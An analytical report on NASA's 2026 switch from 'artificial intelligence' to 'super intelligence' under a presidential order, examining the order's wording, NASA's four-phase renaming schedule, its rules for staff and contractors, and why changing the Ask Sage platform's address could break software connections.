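# NASA's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" under Trump's 2026 order

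## What did Space.com report about NASA, and on what evidence?

In October 2026, NASA was replacing "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in its websites, publications and job titles. President Donald Trump had ordered the change across the federal executive branch on 29 September in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He kept the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new name covers tools that sort photographs as well as the most capable chatbots. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and some of the unease inside NASA came from the similarity between the two terms.

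Most of what outsiders know about NASA's part comes from Josh Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), published on 16 October by Space.com, a news site on spaceflight and astronomy. Dinner reported that NASA was following a four-phase schedule that runs into December. The work covered public web pages, organisational titles, internal websites and computer systems. NASA's planners expected at least one technical step to be "a breaking change", meaning that programs that rely on the system would fail until someone altered them. Staff could not use a transitional phrase like "formerly known as AI". The quotation in the headline comes from one NASA employee.

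### The agency, its head and its offices

An executive order is a written directive in which the president requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. It binds the departments and agencies under the president, including NASA. This order places no duties on private companies, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. NASA therefore had no real choice about whether to comply, though it had some choice about how quickly and thoroughly to do so.

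Jared Isaacman has been NASA's administrator, the head of the agency, since 18 December 2025. The president nominates the administrator and the Senate confirms the nominee. Trump nominated Isaacman, withdrew the nomination and renewed it in November 2025. Isaacman came from business, while most administrators come from science, engineering, universities or public service. He founded the payments company Shift4 at 16 and has flown to orbit twice on SpaceX missions he paid for, according to *A plan written by Trump's NASA pick was leaked* (Wattles, CNN, 2025). At his first meeting with NASA's workforce, the day after he took office, he assured them that Trump strongly supported the agency's mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Meets New Administrator Jared Isaacman*. He also attended the White House lunch that Trump gave for technology executives hours before signing the order.

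Two NASA offices were responsible for carrying out the order. The Office of Communications (OCOMM) handles press work, websites and publications, and the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO) handles computer systems. They jointly issued the internal document at the centre of Dinner's article, an implementation schedule for the new terms. Their instructions apply to every NASA centre, to contractors, and to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Southern California, which Caltech, a private university, runs for NASA under contract. JPL builds and operates robotic spacecraft such as the Mars rovers.

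There was plenty of text to go through, as NASA listed more than 400 uses of AI in the inventory it updated on 14 May, most of them still in trials or at an earlier stage, according to FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*. Outside the Department of Defense, only the Department of Health and Human Services listed more in the 2025 filings. NASA's uses range from finding a rover's way across Mars to helping officials judge whether a mission is ready to fly. Officials used a tool called Holy Grail for the latter before Artemis II, a crewed flight to the Moon.

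### The document, the recordings and the witnesses

Dinner relied on evidence of varying strength: the internal schedule, recordings of a meeting, conversations with employees who would not give their names, and statements NASA sent by email.

The schedule is the best evidence of what NASA instructed its staff to do. OCOMM and OCIO issued it, and Dinner quotes it directly, even noting that the new terms are in bold. There is little reason to doubt that NASA told its staff to use the new terms "effective immediately", or that it set dates for changing existing material. But the schedule doesn't show whether a web team met its deadline, whether the two offices later moved a date, or who at the top wanted the work done quickly.

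NASA officials confirmed to Space.com in writing that the agency was adopting the new term and was already "applying SI" to mission planning, autonomous systems, scientific research and the analysis of complex data. Their wording is itself a small piece of evidence for the change, since they described NASA's work with AI without using the old name. They also promised to keep systems working and to continue communicating research "accurately and transparently". In the passages quoted, they neither confirmed nor disputed the schedule, and they did not address the claim about Isaacman. NASA would probably have said so if it thought the document was a forgery, but that is an inference from silence.

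A reporter can use the recordings to check exactly what people said instead of relying on anyone's memory. At an internal communications meeting, employees told their direct managers that the new name would confuse people, and voiced some frustration that they could not tell the public about the change. One participant objected that "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" already mean different things. One of the people leading the meeting reminded staff that they could send comments to the agency's leadership through an anonymous online box.

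This evidence is solid, but it covers only one meeting of NASA communications staff. Because their job is to choose words, they are the people at NASA most likely to mind a misleading term, and whoever gave the recordings to Space.com presumably minded more than most. The engineers may not have cared, and a recording of a communications meeting can't show whether they did.

The claim of pressure has the weakest support because it comes from one unnamed employee. The quotation alone doesn't show what form the pressure took, such as a direct instruction, a remark in a meeting, or a deadline that managers shortened as they passed it down. Dinner is more cautious in the article than in his headline, and writes only that Isaacman's embrace of the new term may be part of the reason NASA moved so quickly.

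It is also unclear how many anonymous sources Dinner had. He attributes one remark to "one NASA employee" and others to an employee with knowledge of the plan, who could be the same person. An employee could also know about the plan without having heard Isaacman press for it. The claim could still be true. Federal employees who criticise a presidential order have good reason to withhold their names, and a reporter who knows who they are can judge, as readers cannot, whether they were in a position to know.

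Dinner's summary of the order is slightly imprecise. Dinner writes that agencies may not acknowledge the change of terms in their external communications. In the full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, Trump writes that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms. This forbids using the old terms but doesn't clearly forbid mentioning the change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, in fact posted a notice that it was updating its communications to use the new term, according to Arnold & Porter.

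Dinner's version fits how NASA's communicators understood their instructions, so he may have based his reading of the order on how NASA applied it. If this is a mistake, it is a small one, but it is still a reason to prefer his direct quotations from the schedule to his paraphrases where the exact wording matters.

### Whether anyone else has the documents

No other outlet appears to have obtained the schedule or the recordings. *NASA replaces AI with superintelligence under Trump order*, from the Ukrainian news site UA.News, retells Dinner's article and credits Space.com. It is useful for the dates of the four phases, which run from 9 October to 23 December, but it does not independently confirm Dinner's reporting.

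UA.News also changed two details in its retelling. It wrote that "employees" told Space.com they feared confusion among scientists and the public, but Dinner quotes only one employee saying this and takes the rest from the recordings. UA.News spelled the new term as one word, "superintelligence", which researchers use for the far more capable kind of system, whereas Trump's order uses two words. Someone who read only the UA.News version could easily conclude that NASA had announced something about its technology.

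Better support comes from two short pieces of text that are independent of Space.com. By 9 October, a week before Dinner's article, MeriTalk's *NASA Moves to Treat Data, Software as Strategic Assets for AI* had identified a senior official, Kevin Murphy, as "acting NASA chief data and super intelligence officer". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, used "artificial intelligence" in its own wording elsewhere in the article, so the unusual title most likely came from NASA. The title also fits the schedule, which puts job titles in the first phase. At the event MeriTalk covered, Murphy still used both terms, referring to "super intelligence or artificial intelligence".

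The other small piece of evidence is a notice on NASA's science website about a call for research proposals. Its title uses "Generative SI", the term OCOMM and OCIO prescribed in place of "generative AI", which refers to systems that produce text, images and the like. The notice is dated 16 September, before Trump had announced anything, so somebody presumably changed the title later. The notice is therefore good evidence of the new wording, but it doesn't show when NASA adopted it.

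### Timeline

Trump had been trying out names in public before he chose one. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September he ran polls on social media, dropped "Supreme Intelligence" because, he said, its link to the Supreme Court was costing it votes, and left people to choose between "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence", as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', dismisses AI risk concerns* recounts. Two days later he announced a different name. The main dates from then on are these:

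- 22 September: Trump tells the United Nations General Assembly that American documents will now use "super intelligence", in a speech covered by AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).
- 23 September: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, takes up the term at the UN Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.
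- 29 September: Trump signs the order in the evening, after the lunch with technology executives.
- 1 October: Isaacman speaks of the potential of "super intelligence" at a press conference after the launch of Crew-13, a SpaceX astronaut mission.
- 2 October: The government publishes the order in the Federal Register, its official journal.
- 8 October: Trump posts that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY", and the White House puts "SI.gov" in huge letters on its ai.gov website, as described in Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026).
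- 9 October: The dates in NASA's schedule begin.
- 16 October: Space.com publishes Dinner's article.
- 28 November: The 60 days run out in which Trump's science adviser has to send him a proposed legal definition of "super intelligence".
- 30 November: NASA reaches its own deadline for the third phase, which includes the breaking change.
- Early December: If NASA has kept to its schedule, only the fourth phase remains, with 23 December as the deadline.

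## What does Trump's order require, and what does it leave alone?

Trump's order changes the words that federal agencies use from now on but does not change the law on AI. Its four sections set the policy, list the documents that must carry the new term, exempt many older ones, use an existing legal definition, and ask for a new one within 60 days. The order gave the agencies no deadline, no extra money and no procedure for granting exceptions, so NASA had to decide much for itself.

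### Which words have to change

In the full text that Hindustan Times reprinted, section 1 of the order ends by requiring the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The same sentence requires it to refuse to acknowledge the old terms "in any applicable setting".

Trump didn't say which settings are applicable. Read strictly, the rule bars officials from mentioning the old term even to explain the new one. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the order, because Trump himself uses "artificial intelligence" to define "super intelligence" and asks his science adviser to assess the laws that contain the old term, which the adviser can hardly do without acknowledging it. NASA still chose something close to the strict reading when it barred phrases like "formerly known as AI".

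The rule appears in section 1, which is headed "Purpose" and explains why Trump wanted the change. His instructions to agencies are in section 2, which does not repeat the rule. An agency's lawyers could therefore treat the rule as background rather than a separate ban, though few officials would want to test that reading, because Trump calls people who use the old term "THE ENEMY".

Section 2(a) requires agencies to use the new terms in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers, and in "other non-statutory documents within the executive branch". That last phrase covers nearly everything an agency writes, including memos the public never sees. Trump made no exception for scientific or technical writing. He also didn't mention software, and it is debatable whether a web address or a database field name counts as a document.

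Under section 2(b), agencies need not alter "previously issued regulations, Presidential actions, contracts, grants, or other historical documents", though an agency may still rewrite its old reports if it wants to. The exemption applies only to "this section", meaning section 2, so read literally it doesn't apply to the non-acknowledgement rule in section 1.

The order's exemptions include "historical documents", but the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), mistakenly lists "technical documents" instead. The error would matter at NASA, whose engineers write technical documents every day, because the order does not exempt new ones.

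### The limits of law and money

Section 4 limits the order's legal effect. Agencies must carry out the order consistently with existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning with money Congress has provided. Agency heads keep their existing legal authority. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a citizen who finds "AI" on a new NASA page can't use the order to sue NASA.

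These limits are standard. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which appears alongside the statute in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, has the same three provisions, word for word, so they don't suggest that his lawyers had special doubts about this one. Trump assigned only the cost of publishing the order, which falls on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Agencies have to pay for new web pages and altered software from their existing budgets.

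The order also doesn't apply to anyone outside the executive branch. But on 28 November Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, "will soon be making that term mandatory", without saying for whom. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reproduced the post.

The SEC has some ways to press public companies to use the new term, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The agency can define terms, issue guidance, and question companies whose filings use the old name. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking, in which the SEC weighs costs against benefits. Companies could then challenge the rule under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Neither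 the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

Some of the sharpest objections came from the right. Brit Hume, chief political analyst at Fox News, replied that Trump is free to use his term and other Americans are free to use theirs. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, wrote "Artificial Intelligence" five times in a row, as Townhall's *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (2026) showed. A president may generally tell agencies what to call things in their own documents, so their argument doesn't count against the September order, though it would be a strong one against a rule for everybody else.

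### Trying the order on five pieces of text

Suppose that NASA's web and communications staff have five items to deal with in October 2026.

The first is a new press release about software that helps a rover find its way. A press release is a public communication, so section 2(a) applies and NASA calls the software "SI", however ordinary it is.

The second is a 2024 web page about using AI to map craters. Trump included websites in section 2(a) without limiting it to new pages, but he exempted "historical documents" in section 2(b) without defining them. The page looks more like part of a website that NASA has to update if it is NASA's current description of an ongoing project, and more like a historical document if it is a dated news story. The order is unclear on this, and NASA may rewrite the page in either case. If NASA rewrites a dated page, however, later readers will find a term that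 nobody at NASA was using in 2024.

Section 2(b) names grants, so NASA can leave the wording of an existing research grant alone. But a new letter from NASA to the grant holder is official correspondence and has to use the new term. A university could then hold a grant for "artificial intelligence" and receive letters about its work on "super intelligence". The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expected this to be the main practical difficulty for organisations that deal with the government. They will have two sets of terms that describe the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all.

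The fourth item is a NASA report that quotes a federal statute on AI. The order covers the report, which is a "non-statutory document", but not the statute. NASA would misquote Congress if it changed the quoted words, so the sensible course is to leave them as they are and write "SI" in the sentences around them. Read strictly, the non-acknowledgement rule seems to forbid even quoting the old term, unless a quotation from the law is not an "applicable setting". The Justice Department, whose lawyers regularly quote statutes, told staff to use the new term in court filings "when appropriate", according to *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

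Names that Congress chose raise a similar problem. The statute that defines AI also refers to a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. An agency can't rename that committee on its own, and it's unclear what officials should call it in a letter.

Section 2(a) covers documents and doesn't mention job titles, so in theory a "chief AI officer" could keep that title. But the title appears in letters, on web pages and at the foot of reports, all of which must use the new term. If NASA created the title, it can change it, as it seems to have done for Kevin Murphy. If Congress had written the title into law, Congress would have to change it.

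### What counts as super intelligence

Section 3(a) of Trump's order uses the definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which had become law nearly six years earlier, on 1 January 2021. In that act, Congress defined AI as a "machine-based system" that can work towards objectives people have given it by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

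The system must run on a machine, and people must supply its objectives. It must produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect something in the physical world or in a virtual one, such as a computer network. Congress also described how these systems work. They use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options for information or action.

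A rover's route-finding software easily fits this definition. Engineers give the rover a destination, and the software turns camera images of the ground ahead into a map of slopes and rocks, then picks a path. An email filter also fits, because it learns from old messages to predict whether a new one is junk. A simple thermostat is a harder case. Its decisions change a room's temperature, which may be enough for the first sentence of the definition, but it doesn't build a model of anything. Congress didn't make clear whether a system must also fit the added description.

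The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so a system doesn't have to match a person at anything to qualify, let alone reach what researchers call superintelligence. On 30 September, federal agencies had to call an email filter "super intelligence", even though it had been "artificial intelligence" on 28 September and its code hadn't changed.

The order defines "super intelligence" using the same statutory definition of artificial intelligence that Trump used for "AI" in his January 2025 order, as Counsel Stack's copy shows, so the two names cover exactly the same things. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the new order changes federal terminology but leaves the scope of the law as it was until Congress amends the statutes. The main risk for companies is overlooking a rule that applies to them. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review (2026) warned that a federal document with no mention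 of "artificial intelligence" may just be using the new name, so a search for the old one could miss it.

### The White House's reasons

In section 1, Trump writes that American scientists named the field 70 years ago and that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" then. He says the most advanced systems do more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. They help people to be more inventive and to do things in science, medicine and other fields that were impossible before. On this view, the old name understates what the technology can do, and the government should update its vocabulary. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise argues that "artificial intelligence" implies mere imitation or automation and that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today".

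Trump's premise about progress is sound, but his conclusion is weaker. He argues from the most advanced systems, while section 3(a) applies the name to every system, including the email filter. Also, "artificial" in the field's name means made by people, not weak or fake, so the word stays just as accurate when systems become much more capable.

Trump himself has talked more about how the words sound. At the United Nations on 22 September he complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and said the new name "sounds much better", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The longer transcription in The Western Journal's *Trump Attempts to Officially Give AI a New 'Much More Accurate' Name* (2026) has him adding, "Let's see if I have any power", and saying "AI" again a few sentences later. *Trump renames AI 'super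 intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) cautions that published versions of the speech differ in places. On the day of the order he called "artificial" a "fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that he had promised an "AI Force" in September. On 4 October, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that he was now calling it a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At a rally in Bullhead City, Arizona, in mid-October he said the technology needed watching because it might become "too super", according to the Kazakh newspaper site Kazpravda.kz's *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»* (2026). He may have been playing with the word or expressing doubts about the technology.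 In late November he scolded the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "Artificial" on air "over and over again". At a chip factory in Phoenix on 4 December, he praised the new term but added, "We have to be a little bit careful with that", because the technology might sometimes be too super, according to the transcript in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026).

### The branding criticism

Critics think Trump is trying to solve a public opinion problem by changing vocabulary. Jowi Morales argued in Tom's Hardware that Americans worry about electricity bills, noise from data centres and AI systems that get out of control, and that a new name changes none of this. Morales cited a poll in which 79% of Americans put AI safety ahead of having the most advanced models, and 73% said they would resist a data centre in their neighbourhood.

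Morales didn't name the pollster. The 73% matches a Quinnipiac University poll that Hindustan Times cited via Bloomberg, in which 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community and 71% wanted stricter limits on AI. The two may be the same poll, though the other figures come from different questions. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet that found the renaming "curious", cited Gallup instead. In 2026, 39% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, while 9% thought it does more good than harm and 52% thought the two were about equal.

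The polls show that AI is unpopular and that many people object to something more specific than its name. They can't show why Trump signed the order. They also can't show whether the new name will work, because none of the questions these outlets reported was about the name.

Supporters' own statements are better evidence of the motive. Trump wrote in the order that the new term captures the "promise" of the technology and the "limitless opportunities" it creates, which is a reason to like the name but doesn't show that it is accurate. According to Stanciuc, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos told Fox News that he liked "SI" because "'artificial' is not a very flattering thing". So the White House and its critics may agree more than they seem to about the name's purpose, but they disagree about whether the public's worries deserve a different answer.

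TechRadar columnist Lance Ulanoff went further, arguing that the renaming drew attention away from Trump's real message at the United Nations, which was that he didn't want AI regulated at home or abroad, as Stan recounted. The new name and that message did come at about the same time. Trump promised in the speech not to "stifle growth", and the next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term while telling the Security Council that the United States rejected any global system of control, according to MeriTalk. But Trump openly opposed regulation in the same speech, so the new name hardly concealed his position.

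### The definition that was due in November

Section 3(b) also required Kratsios to send Trump, within 60 days, proposed legislation with a federal definition of "super intelligence" that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one for AI, list any changes that other statutes would need, and recommend further steps for the president.

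The order asks Kratsios for a definition that reflects the capabilities in section 1, which are those of the most advanced systems. Such a definition would be narrower than the present one and would leave out the email filter and probably much of what NASA does with AI. Agencies would then have no approved name for the excluded systems, because "super intelligence" would no longer fit and the order would still rule out "artificial intelligence". Kratsios could keep the old definition under the new name, but it would not reflect the capabilities in section 1. He could also propose two categories, which would probably mean bringing back the old term or inventing a third.

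Wiley's lawyers expected the proposal to affect the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws behind federal AI standards and research. If Congress narrowed the definition in those laws, some systems could fall outside programmes and duties that now cover them. Within the law, Trump can replace the order's definition himself, but he needs Congress to change a statute.

The 60 days ended on 28 November. By early December, no one had publicly reported that Kratsios had submitted a proposal, and no text had been published. He may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the proposal to the president but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Until Trump or Congress acts, NASA's term "super intelligence" covers the same things that federal law called "artificial intelligence" in 2021.

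## What did NASA tell its staff to change, and by when?

NASA told its staff to start using "super intelligence" and "SI" immediately in anything new, and to change existing websites, job titles and computer systems in four phases ending on 23 December. The implementation schedule from OCOMM and OCIO also has rules for related words. NASA took some of these requirements directly from Trump's order and based others on its interpretation of the order. On several points, it asked more of its staff than Trump had asked of NASA.

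### What the rules cover

According to the passages Dinner quoted in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, the new terms apply to presentations, exhibits, printed materials, media interviews and any "other collateral or content" for outside audiences. That would include conference slides, visitor-centre panels and an engineer's interview with a local radio station. Interviews are probably the hardest to control, because nobody can edit what an engineer has already said on air.

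Inside the agency, the rules apply to official messages to employees, internal websites and NASA's style guides. The style guides may matter most in the long run because the agency's writers and editors check their text against them.

Computer systems count if NASA refers to them in public communications or official materials. A small program that two engineers use and nobody writes about seems exempt. But "official materials" could include user manuals and budget requests, so the condition may not exempt much.

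The effect on scientific papers is less clear. A journal article is content for an external audience, and the instruction Dinner quotes applies to "in-scope content/publications". But journals have their own editors, NASA scientists often have university co-authors who are free to write "artificial intelligence", and Dinner quotes no rule for such papers.

### Words to replace, avoid and keep

"Generative AI" becomes "generative SI", and other compounds seem to follow the same pattern. In a release for a White House science summit on 8 October, NASA wrote of "SI-enabled scientific discovery" and announced ten fellowships for doctoral students with skills in "super intelligence (SI)" and in science or engineering. The fellowships are part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. When NASA announced its own part in the programme in July, it used "artificial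 intelligence" and "AI" throughout. The students NASA wants have probably taken courses in "artificial intelligence" and will have to realise that the release means the same subject.

The same problem affects a call for research proposals on the atmosphere. NASA's *A.14 Atmosphere Several Corrections* (2026) records that the agency added a section headed "Use of Generative AI" to the call at the end of July. The later notice with "Generative SI" in its title, on NASA's *Digital Transformation (DT)* page, concerns the same call. An applicant who reads both has to work out that they refer to the same kind of tool.

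NASA staff may not write "SI, also/formerly known as AI", even for a short time, although an organisation changing a term would normally give both names for a few months. The ban on "also" is odder than the ban on "formerly", because people outside the federal government still call the technology AI and "also known as AI" would be accurate.

NASA also steered its messaging away from the word "automation". Staff are supposed to emphasise how the technologies "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity", a phrase from section 1 of the order. This affects how NASA describes the technology as well as what it calls it. In January, for example, NASA described how astronomers had used an AI-assisted technique to find rare objects in the Hubble telescope's archive. "Automation" is a fair word for such software, which is useful partly because it can go through images that people would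 need far longer to inspect. The preferred phrase draws attention to the astronomers instead. It can also be accurate, but readers who see only that description learn less about what the software did.

Dinner describes this as guidance on messaging, so it may not stop an engineer from writing "automation" in a technical specification. Banning the word there would be awkward because, for example, "automated planning" is the established name of the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. NASA officials evidently don't object to the related word "autonomous", since they used "autonomous systems" in their statement to Space.com.

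According to Dinner, three technical terms remain acceptable: "machine learning", which means software that learns patterns from data; "large language models", the text-trained systems behind most current chatbots; and "chatbot" itself. Trump's order doesn't mention any of them, so NASA didn't strictly need to permit them, but doing so was useful because a nervous editor might otherwise have replaced them too. Writers who think "super intelligence" is misleading can often name the method instead, which is usually more precise.

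That won't help with names. One NASA research programme is called Foundational Artificial Intelligence for the Moon and Mars, or FAIMM. NASA could rename it, in which case the acronym would no longer fit, or treat the name as part of an existing document and leave it. Presumably nobody expects NASA to change company names such as OpenAI, but Dinner quotes no rule for either case.

Suppose a NASA press officer had written in August, "NASA is using artificial intelligence to automate the search for landslides in satellite images, and a generative AI tool drafts a report on each one." A version that follows the rules closely would be, "NASA is using super intelligence to amplify scientists' ingenuity in the search for landslides in satellite images, and a generative SI tool drafts a report on each one." The press officer couldn't add "(formerly known as AI)" after either new term.

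But the rules as reported also seem to allow this sentence: "NASA is using machine learning to search satellite images for landslides, and a large language model drafts a report on each one." It avoids both the old name and the new one, and gives the reader more information than the August sentence did. A manager might still reject it, since NASA was trying to show that it had adopted the new term.

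### The four phases

Existing material follows a slower timetable. The dates below are the ones that UA.News took from Dinner's article.

| Phase | Deadline | What NASA planned to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably 9 October | The main NASA websites about AI; job titles |
| 2 | No separate date reported | Popular pages on NASA's main and science websites; the web address of JPL's AI group |
| 3 | 30 November | Work that includes a new address for Ask Sage, an AI platform that federal agencies use |
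| 4 | 23 December | Websites with fewer visitors; internal computer systems and tools |

These dates fit Dinner's description of the schedule as "extending into December". UA.News' Ukrainian version, *NASA замінює ШІ на суперінтелект за указом Трампа*, gives the same dates, so a translation error is unlikely. But both versions come from UA.News, which changed other details when it retold Dinner's article and could also have misread a date.

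UA.News wrote only that the four phases run "from October 9 to December 23". Its other two dates are deadlines for finishing work, so 9 October may be the deadline for phase 1 rather than the day work began. MeriTalk had printed Kevin Murphy's new title by then, and UA.News described phase 1 in the past tense and phase 2 in the present. If 9 October was a deadline, NASA gave itself ten days from Trump's signature to change its job titles and its most prominent pages about AI. It gave itself 85 days for the whole job.

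Murphy's title shows what phase 1 involved. Before the order, NASA listed him as "NASA Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer (Acting)" on its *AI Inventory* page and as "Acting Chief Data and AI Officer" in an item from May. The title itself is easy to change, but the inventory page also gave a contact mailbox named after its initials, CAIO. Because NASA had published the mailbox on an official page, it seems to fall under the rule on computer systems, and anyone who had saved the address would need to know about a new one.

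The phases run roughly from most to least visible to the public. This order makes sense if the aim is to show compliance quickly, and it gives technical staff more time for changes that could cause trouble. NASA's planners expected only the Ask Sage change to break existing connections between programs.

The order gave Kratsios until 28 November to propose a new definition, and NASA planned to finish phase 3 on 30 November. NASA therefore planned to rename nearly everything its readers are likely to see before it could know the term's final definition. If Trump or Congress adopts a narrower one, staff may have to recheck the same pages to decide which systems still qualify. But NASA could hardly have waited, because the order already applied.

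### Contractors and JPL

The new terms and the ban on "AI" also apply to staff at JPL and NASA's other contractors, who are not federal employees. Dinner doesn't report what legal route NASA used.

The simplest explanation is that NASA controls its own publications. If a contractor's employee writes a page for NASA's website, NASA can decide what the page calls the technology. JPL's website is part of NASA's, so the same reasoning covers the pages of JPL's AI group. The order doesn't have to bind Caltech, as long as NASA has a contract that lets it direct or approve what Caltech produces for it.

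NASA wouldn't have to rewrite those contracts, because the order exempts existing ones. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, Wiley's lawyers expected the new terms to appear in future solicitations, the documents in which agencies invite companies to bid.

NASA has less say over the wording of work that is further removed from its own publications. On 10 September, NASA announced an AI model for studying the Moon that it had built with IBM. If the two launch another, IBM can call it AI in its own announcement while NASA calls it SI, but they would have to negotiate the wording of a joint announcement. The rules cover presentations to external audiences, so they apply to a JPL scientist who presents a NASA project at a conference. Trump's order gives NASA no say over the wording of a newspaper column that the same scientist writes in a private capacity. A research paper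 by authors from JPL and several universities falls somewhere between the presentation and the column.

### How NASA's rules compare with the order

NASA's basic instruction to use the new terms copies the order. "Generative SI" follows almost automatically, because "generative AI" contains "AI", one of the two terms Trump wanted replaced.

NASA had to interpret Trump's order to apply it to interviews and computer systems. It treated interviews as "public communications", which can reasonably include speech. It was more cautious with computer systems, covering only those that appear in public or official material, which at least connects them to something the order mentions.

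The ban on "formerly known as AI" is NASA's interpretation of the non-acknowledgement rule, and not all agencies read that rule the same way. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* reports that the National Institutes of Health, the main federal agency for medical research, told visitors to its website that they might see both terms during the transition. The Navy forbade its personnel to use or endorse the old term in any official capacity, which is about as strict as NASA's rule. But the article's account of the Navy policy defines SI as systems "previously referred to as" artificial intelligence. NASA's staff may not write that phrase, and it is hard to see how the Navy could have explained its policy without a similar one.

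NASA later told the public more about the change than its communications staff had thought they could. Friesen's (2024) general explainer on NASA's website is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?*, and NASA last updated it on 6 November. Its description opens by citing Executive Order 14434 and stating that NASA "is working to update its communications", which acknowledges the change without using the old name. The National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology posted almost identical notices, so the agencies probably shared a text or copied one another. Either NASA relaxed its position after the meeting that Space.com's source recorded, or the staff there had thought the ban was wider than it was.

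NASA went furthest beyond the order in its guidance on "automation". One reason Trump gave for the new name was that the most advanced systems do more than automate, but he didn't ask agencies to stop describing automation. NASA turned that reason into writing advice and applied it to its messaging about AI in general, including software with much narrower abilities.

NASA's treatment of old material partly interprets the order and partly adds to it. NASA had good reason to change Friesen's explainer, which is a current reference page, but it could probably have left the September notice about generative AI alone as a historical document. The Navy, by contrast, told its people to use the new terms at once but did not require them to amend previously published documents, according to *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026). Under its memo, personnel should also keep citing existing laws in the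 words Congress used. Dinner quotes no such rule from NASA's schedule, although NASA's lawyers would presumably give the same advice.

The Navy gave senior commanders 30 days to review public releases, internal web portals and external presentations, after which they had to report that they had finished. NASA set a longer deadline for a wider range of material, including rarely visited pages and tools that only its own staff use. It could have cited the order's condition about available funds to justify leaving its least-read pages until someone had another reason to update them.

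## Why could changing a name break NASA software?

A program that relies on another program needs its exact address, which somebody has usually typed into the code or a settings file. If the address changes, the program keeps trying the old one. NASA's planners expected this problem with Ask Sage, the AI platform in the third phase of their schedule. According to UA.News's summary of *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, the "breaking change" in the plan is Ask Sage's new web address, which could disrupt APIs (application programming interfaces, the addresses and rules by which one program calls another).

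Programmers routinely use "breaking change" to warn anyone whose code may need altering, so the phrase doesn't mean that NASA expected a system to go down. Its use here shows that someone at NASA had noticed the problem at least six weeks before the deadline.

UA.News doesn't give the old or new address or say how many NASA programs use Ask Sage. Outsiders have to infer the rest from how such connections normally work and from Ask Sage's published instructions for programmers.

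### What Ask Sage is, and whose address it was

Ask Sage lets an organisation's staff use AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in one place. Users can chat with a model, give it collections of their own documents to draw on, or set up agents for multi-step tasks. According to Ask Sage's documentation, the platform also marks which models are cleared for sensitive government data and which are subject to export controls. Those labels would be useful at NASA because Kevin Murphy, who holds the new "super intelligence" title, has said the agency must manage export-controlled and proprietary information as it shares more data.

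BigBear.ai, a Virginia company, completed its purchase of Ask Sage in January for about $250 million, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage* (2026). MarketBeat reported that BigBear.ai's chief executive, Kevin McAleenan, later said NASA, an Army intelligence command and the Naval Research Laboratory had signed contracts to use the platform. In *BigBear.ai Finalizes 250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*, McAleenan said the platform was "already operating at scale in mission-critical environments". That is a vendor's general description of its customers, and it doesn't show that any NASA mission depends on Ask Sage.

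It is unclear how NASA's staff use it. They probably do more than type questions into a chat page, because a new address can break integrations only if some already exist.

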